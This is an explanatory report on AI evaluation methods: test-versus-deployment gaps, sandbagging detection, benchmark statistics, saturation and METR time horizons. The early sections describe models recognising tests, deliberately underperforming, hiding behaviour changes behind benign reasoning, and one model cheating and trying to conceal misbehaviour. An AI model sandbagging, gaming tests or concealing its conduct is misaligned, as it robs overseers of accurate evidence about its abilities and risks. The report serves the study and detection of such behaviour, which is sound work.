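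Invented scenarios can include more temptation, but extra detail may not make them convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether a model recognizes a test depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. If so, adding believable names and emails to a simulated company would help less than giving the agent a job someone might really ask it to do.

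### Comparing tests with real use

A tester can also accept that models recognise some tests, and measure how much difference it makes. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in tests and P_D is how often it occurs in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If other evidence suggests that ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the model is well over the limit despite passing the test.

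Averaging over more runs can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. In an equal mix of the two, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use behaves well 50% of the time on average, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. Testers therefore have to report the two rates separately.

Some conclusions hold even if a model behaves very differently in tests than in real use. If a model completed an attack in a test, it *can* complete that attack, whatever it believed about the situation. A claim about how often it would do so in real use is much weaker. Measuring the difference in behavior requires a real counterpart to the test, which is hard to find. Many red-teaming scenarios exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say that the difference must remain undetermined in those cases.

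### Reading the model's reasoning

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back (sandbagging). Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and had another model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually unhelpful answers. People reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than earlier ones, since a model that learned to sandbag during training might show such a drop. It found drops on eight of about 200 tasks. Refusals explained three of them, and other ordinary causes explained another three. Anthropic didn't fully understand the last two but thought they were harmless. It accepts that both checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

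A model that says it intends to do badly may still answer correctly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a heightened awareness of testing led older models to underperform. One model expressed an intention to underperform on 489 MMLU questions that it could normally answer, but it still answered 382 of them correctly.

Reasoning can also hide a change in a model's behaviour without any sign of deceit. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, it barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. The written reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the problem. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and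 off. Behaviour changed at least as much on the most test-like questions as on the others, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the result.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly overt, and that OpenAI detected them and reported them to METR. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and to its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

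This argument assumes that more dangerous tendencies would be just as visible, but a developer could catch all the clumsy misbehaviour and still miss the careful kind. For the same reason, a sudden drop in visible misbehaviour would make METR more worried. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's test of unauthorised break-ins could be due to better training or to the model recognising the test. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't show which explanation is right, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

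### Recovering hidden ability by training

If a model is sandbagging, further training on the task may bring out what it can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with "password-locked" models, trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. It sometimes also restored other abilities hidden behind different passwords.

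In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging, though it is still a better estimate of what the model can do.

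The method depends on having correct examples, or at least a way to recognise good work. The hardest case would be a model that hid an ability no human expert has, because nobody could write the examples. Testers could still reward the model for success on tasks with results they can check, such as breaking into a practice network, but not on tasks where they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

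## How much does a difference between two scores mean?

On an invented benchmark of 500 items, each a single question or task, model A solves 410 and model B solves 390, so A leads by 82% to 78%. Even if both models tried their best and neither cheated, A may not be the better model. It may have had a lucky run, or the benchmark may happen to contain more items that suit it.

### These items or all items like them

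How convincing the lead is depends on what someone wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar items the designers could have chosen.

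Benchmark accuracy is uncertain because a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of items also involves luck. For example, suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 items, solves another 100 half the time and never solves the last 50, so it averages 80%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. For generalized accuracy after one run, it is

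SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 points

For benchmark accuracy, only the 100 unpredictable items contribute to the standard error, which is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500, or 1.0 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Standard error, in points | One run | Average of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Generalized accuracy | 1.8 | 1.5 |

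In this example, more runs barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy, because they add no information about other items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Most readers of a score want to know the model's generalized accuracy, since their own work won't consist of the benchmark's items. But the formula assumes that the items are a random sample of the wider set, and few of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. If the designers left out the hardest kind of task, the interval won't reflect that.

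### Comparing two models on the same items

If A and B had each taken a different set of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for A's 4-point lead would run from about −1 to 9, so chance could explain it. Because they took the same items, the tester can use a paired comparison:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

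Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pairing helps because the difficulty of items that both models solved or both failed cancels out. Both models solved 360 of the items and both failed 60, so those 420 items don't show which is better. The comparison depends entirely on the other 80 items, of which A alone solved 50 and B alone solved 30.

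*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, that implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. A reader who has only the published scores can assume that correlation as a rule of thumb, but a proper paired comparison requires the results on each item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore asks developers to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

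Designers can also work out beforehand how many items they need. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on an item. For A and B, v is about 0.16, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,400 items. Miller's example, which assumes no variation between runs, calls for 969 items and leads to the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. It uses a v of 1/9, but the assumptions Miller states give 1/12, which would lower the number to about 730. With ordinary variation between runs, however, 1,000 items may be too few.

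### Running the test again

For agents, the variation between runs can be as large as the leads that companies advertise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens and then followed different strategies.

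If a tester runs each of n items K times and averages the results for each item, then

SE² = (variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

Repeating the test reduces only the noise from variation between runs. In a paired comparison, this is often the larger source of noise, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. Without pairing, one model needs a lead of 11 points for statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

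Testers sometimes try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's success rates on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model might always pass the items it had passed more than half the time and always fail the others. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce it. Agents' scores vary even at temperature zero, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

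### Items that belong together

Ten questions about one passage contain less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. If items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 500 items were five questions on each of 100 passages, and ρ were 0.5, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 points. If a model always got the five questions on a passage all right or all wrong, the benchmark would in effect have only 100 items.

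Miller measured this effect on results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the groups tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled. The adjustment made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to calculate it for each benchmark.

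### Small tests

The intervals so far assume that measured scores follow a bell curve around the true score. This works well for tests with thousands of items but badly for small ones. If a model solves all 20 items in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail.

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the mathematical result behind the bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this interval on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 items, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It did worse with fewer items, and the usual correction for groups didn't fix the problem. The simulations included models that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, for which the approximation is worst, so the error may be smaller for a model that scores about 50%.

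They recommend the Wilson interval, which works even for perfect scores, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For 20 successes out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. The 3/n rule for clean safety records deals with the same problem. Small samples are also a problem in large benchmarks when people draw conclusions from individual categories. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

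### Giving items different weights

An average counts every item equally, although a very easy item reveals almost nothing about a strong model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes each item with the formula for ability used earlier:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% of the time when a is 3. Software estimates θ, a and b together from a table of which models solved which items. The ability estimates are comparable even if the models took different items, so researchers can also put several benchmarks on a common scale.

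This makes shorter tests possible. The information an item provides about a model is

I = a² × P(1 − P)

so the best items separate models sharply and are about as difficult as the model can manage. An adaptive test picks the most informative item, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and repeats. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score on three safety benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, however, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks in the study. Most of the saving therefore comes from asking fewer questions, and careful selection matters mainly when a test is very short.

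Item response theory can also find faulty items. On a sound item, stronger models succeed more often. If they succeed *less* often, the answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They added a floor, c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling, d, for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model:

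P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0, which makes the predicted chance of success fall as ability rises. They flagged the 874 items that fitted better with d at 0. In one of these, a question about Japanese business etiquette, the answer labelled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

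Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, and it did almost as well as their own. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% were mislabelled, compared with 95% for their own method. Both figures leave out items with no single best answer. They judged the items by having GPT-5.4 combine the opinions of several strong models, so neither figure accounts for mistakes that strong models share. A person still has to check the flagged items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that an item may correlate weakly with the total score because the benchmark measures several abilities, not because the item is faulty.

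### When one ability isn't enough

The basic formula assumes that a more able model is more likely to answer each item correctly. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may fit language models better than people, because all language models start by learning to predict internet text.

Two models with nearly equal scores can do well on different questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found clear cases of this among 1,348 models tested on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

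Luo and colleagues added a term to the formula to account for each model's tendency to do better or worse depending on which answer is correct. Leaving that term out of the scores moved two models hundreds of places in opposite directions, although their totals differed by only 14 items. In a separate experiment, such patterns were stronger when the grader compared the probabilities of the option letters rather than the full answers. A small difference in total score can therefore depend on the answer format.

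The formula also assumes that success on one item is correlated with success on another only because both depend on ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two items can also depend on the same additional skill, so the assumption can fail even if the model remembers nothing between questions.

A third difficulty is the small number of test-takers. Human exams can draw on thousands of people, while a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that running one model many times doesn't help, because the runs aren't independent test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into two halves and estimated *a* separately in each. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest values in one half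 kept only 28% of that value in the other. Statistical limits on extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Testers who shorten a benchmark should therefore check the shorter version on models that weren't used to choose the items.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate item difficulty while allowing for the luck involved in choosing the items. In a simple version,

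log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + u

where p is the chance that a model solves an item, θ is the model's ability and u is how easy the item is. The tester assumes that the values of u come from a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. Averaging the model's predicted success rate over the whole curve gives its generalized accuracy.

The study applied this method to 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but had narrower intervals. The method gains this precision by making more assumptions, such as that item difficulties follow a single bell curve. That assumption would fit poorly if a benchmark consisted mostly of trivial and impossible items. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions.

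The results also showed where the uncertainty came from. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. Their success on the table task varied less between runs of the same question than on the argument task, but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the argument task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to which questions the models failed.

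### Differences outside the error bars

All these methods assume that the test itself stays the same. As the first section described, changing the scaffold or the machine on which an agent works can change a score by several points. Anthropic found a smaller hardware effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Its engineers have also noticed that scores seem to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this.

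Suppose differences in setup typically shift the gap between A and B by 2 points in either direction. The standard error of the difference then rises from 1.8 to √(1.8² + 2²), or about 2.7, and the interval for A's lead again runs from about −1 to 9. Adding test items would shrink the 1.8 but not the 2, which testers have to remove by matching the setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers did some of this in version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results.

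Some errors in a test change every score without changing the ranking much. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. The faulty version was still fairly good for ranking agents but would have been a poor basis for deciding whether an agent had passed a fixed threshold.

Readers often can't tell whether two scores came from matching setups. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. When they grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the groups and the limit on output length for 95.6%. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported results for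 the same model and benchmark, the outside testers supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The database relies partly on automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original reports.

Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues use that threshold for every benchmark, whatever its size. Chance could easily produce a 5-point gap on a test with 30 questions but is very unlikely to do so on one with thousands, so the 51.9% doesn't show how often differences in setup caused the gap.

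### How much uncertainty a decision can tolerate

| Decision | Interval it can tolerate |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking progress over several years | Several points either way, if the trend is much larger |
| Choosing between two models that cost the same | One that includes zero |
| Replacing a model when switching is expensive | One that lies above the gain that would pay for the switch |
| Announcing that a new model is better | One that excludes zero, after allowing for how many versions the developer tried |
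| Clearing a model of a dangerous ability | One that lies entirely below the threshold |

A buyer who must choose between A and B at the same price should pick A even if the difference in scores is not significant. If the buyer was equally uncertain about both models' abilities beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 94% with the unpaired standard error and 99% with the paired one. The Bayesian method makes such probabilities easy to calculate, which Bowyer and colleagues count among its main benefits. If switching to A is only worthwhile if it is at least 2 points better, the probability that A is that much better is about 87% with the paired standard error, and the buyer may want a longer test.

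A safety threshold is harder because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Juniper, the invented model from earlier, solved 33 of 100 troubleshooting questions, which left its developer's 35% threshold inside the interval of about 25% to 43%. With the Bayesian method, the probability that Juniper's true success rate is above the threshold is about 35%. Adding protections makes sense if

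0.35 × cost of leaving out needed protections > 0.65 × cost of adding unneeded ones

which is true if leaving them out would be at least 1.9 times as bad. For help with biological weapons, most people would put the ratio far higher.

The developer could instead require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. With 100 questions, Juniper would then have to score 25% or less. If it kept scoring 33%, the developer would need about 2,100 questions to show that the true rate was below 35%. This rule protects against missing a dangerous model but also flags many harmless ones. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail it about five times in six on a 100-question test and get protections it doesn't need. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the score, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever rule lets the model pass.

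## How does a test stay useful as models improve and change?

More questions make a score more precise, but the score can still lose its meaning within months, either because the best models all start to score about the same or because models change in ways that alter what the test measures. Suppose one company's models score 40% on a hacking test in March and 30% in September. The newer model may be worse at hacking, or it may be better but refuse more often. Harder tasks solve the first problem, but they don't help a tester find out why the September score fell.

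### When the best models score alike

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with regular use, clear scoring and current leaderboards. They then added others, including widely cited benchmarks and some in languages other than English.

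They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the field again. To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

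saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. For a benchmark with n items, Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n, instead of the n in the usual standard error formula, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results.

On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). That count depends heavily on using √n. Suppose the top and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 items. By the usual formula, the gap is 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the index is still 0.82, which counts as high saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking changed little. The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses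 the best score so far as the ceiling.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index gives the same score gap more weight when a benchmark has more items. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

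Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. It is still plausible that secrecy makes no difference, since developers can train on similar tasks without seeing the secret ones.

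Saturation can be good news, because on a valid benchmark it means that models have mastered the task. It can also happen quickly, even on tests designed to be very hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

### When the model or the grader changes

A tester can often find out why a score moved by changing one thing at a time.

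| What changed | How to isolate its effect |
| --- | --- |
| The model refuses more | Count refusals separately from failed attempts, and test a helpful-only version |
| The model reasons for longer | Compare the old and new models at several equal token budgets |
| The model has new tools | Run it with the old tools as well |
| The company updated the model without renaming it | Rerun a fixed set of tasks every week or month |
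| A new model judge replaced the old one | Have both judges mark the same stored answers |

To keep a test useful over time, the tester needs to record the exact model version, date, prompts, scaffold, settings, grader version and full transcript of each run. Suppose an old grader accepts 60% of a set of stored answers and its replacement accepts 66%. If next month's score is 6 points higher, the increase probably comes from the new grader rather than a better model. A tester who kept only the scores couldn't discover this, because there would be no old answers to regrade.

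Test conditions can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, so the number means little without them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks, where it can reason and use tools. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect of reasoning.

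When a test needs new tasks, the simplest way to connect old and new scores is to run old models on the new version. Companies withdraw old models, however, so designers should also keep some tasks from the old test. With item response theory, these shared items can put both versions on one scale. If b is an item's difficulty and θ a model's ability, then

θ on the old scale = θ on the new scale + (average b of the shared items on the old scale − their average b on the new scale)

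If the shared items have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one, the tester adds 0.8 to every ability measured with the new test. This simple adjustment assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales and that no shared items have leaked. Suppose two of 20 shared items leaked and now look 3 units easier. The shared items' average difficulty on the new scale falls by 0.3, and every new model looks 0.3 units more able than it is. Testers should compare each shared item's difficulty on the two scales and drop any that moved much more than the rest.

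### METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores mean little outside the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale in hours of human work instead. METR, where they developed it, pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

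P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each task in a family of similar tasks gets less weight.

The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. For 80%, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.6. Then 16 hours has to be halved 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, times, which gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because a reliable estimate would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

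A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The model doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

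### From version 1.0 to the November update

METR revised the test in early 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which left 102 of the original 170 unchanged. It also moved to new test software.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
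| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

METR ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software, but the effect on time horizons was small. Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

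Version 1.1 still had too few long tasks. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated test. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because only five tasks were that long. A month later, the same shortage helped make METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol highly uncertain.

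The November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra, of METR, had calculated in January that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, though her own median forecast was 24 hours.

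Models did much worse when the work required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A horizon of a week therefore applies to tasks whose results a program can check. Judgement tasks are also harder to compare over time, because the researchers who score them may change their standards or leave.

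### How far to trust the horizon

The estimates for the strongest models depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In a review of its own method, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which extended it further into the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. METR also corrected a fitting error in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

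METR replies that reasonable alternative curves mostly give results inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more. About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks it did very well on. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon.

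The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that a typical person's time may differ from a task's true length by up to a factor of three, and an expert's estimate by up to a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

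The doubling time is more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that doubles every horizon shifts the whole trend upwards without changing how fast it rises. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that and asked METR for the data.

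In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily across shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

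This matters most for interpreting the past trend. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to an hour, and much of that rise crossed the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in hours, and they find human time is a good guide to difficulty overall. But their result undermines the idea that every doubling represents the same improvement.

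Critics also object that the tasks cover too little, since nearly all are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original test had very few tasks between two and four hours long, many of them from hacking contests, so a company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on such contests. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* adds that the long tasks require more specialist knowledge than the short ones. A model that fails them may lack that knowledge rather than the ability to sustain a long task.

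METR accepts much of this criticism. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Version 1.1 and the November update reduced the shortage of long tasks, but they can't separate task length from specialist knowledge, because few tasks that take an expert a week require no expertise.

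Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a claim such as "progress is speeding up" requires a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. This objection applies to every capability scale. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Measuring in hours doesn't fully solve this problem, because a steady doubling looks like explosive growth on an axis of hours and like a constant pace on an axis of doublings, and the data can't show which axis matches "ability".

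Hours are still a useful unit in practice, though. A manager deciding whether to give a model a two-day task needs an estimate of how well it does on tasks of that length, and doesn't have to know how much ability a doubling represents.

### Joining many benchmarks

Another way to build a measure that outlasts any single test is to combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats each benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a single question, with its own difficulty and its own power to separate models. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new one took only a hard benchmark, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores help show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be compared. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains,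 not every model has to take every benchmark. Designers can retire saturated benchmarks and add new ones without starting a new scale.

The disadvantage is that the units are arbitrary, and one number can hide large differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone. On software engineering, it scored 164 and Fable scored 167, so the overall ranking would have misled a company that wanted a model for programming.

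Combined scales also show progress speeding up by different amounts, as one would expect from Lewis's argument. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch cautions that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and companies can therefore train models intensively.

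Companies can also track pretraining loss, which needs no benchmark. During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend and proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

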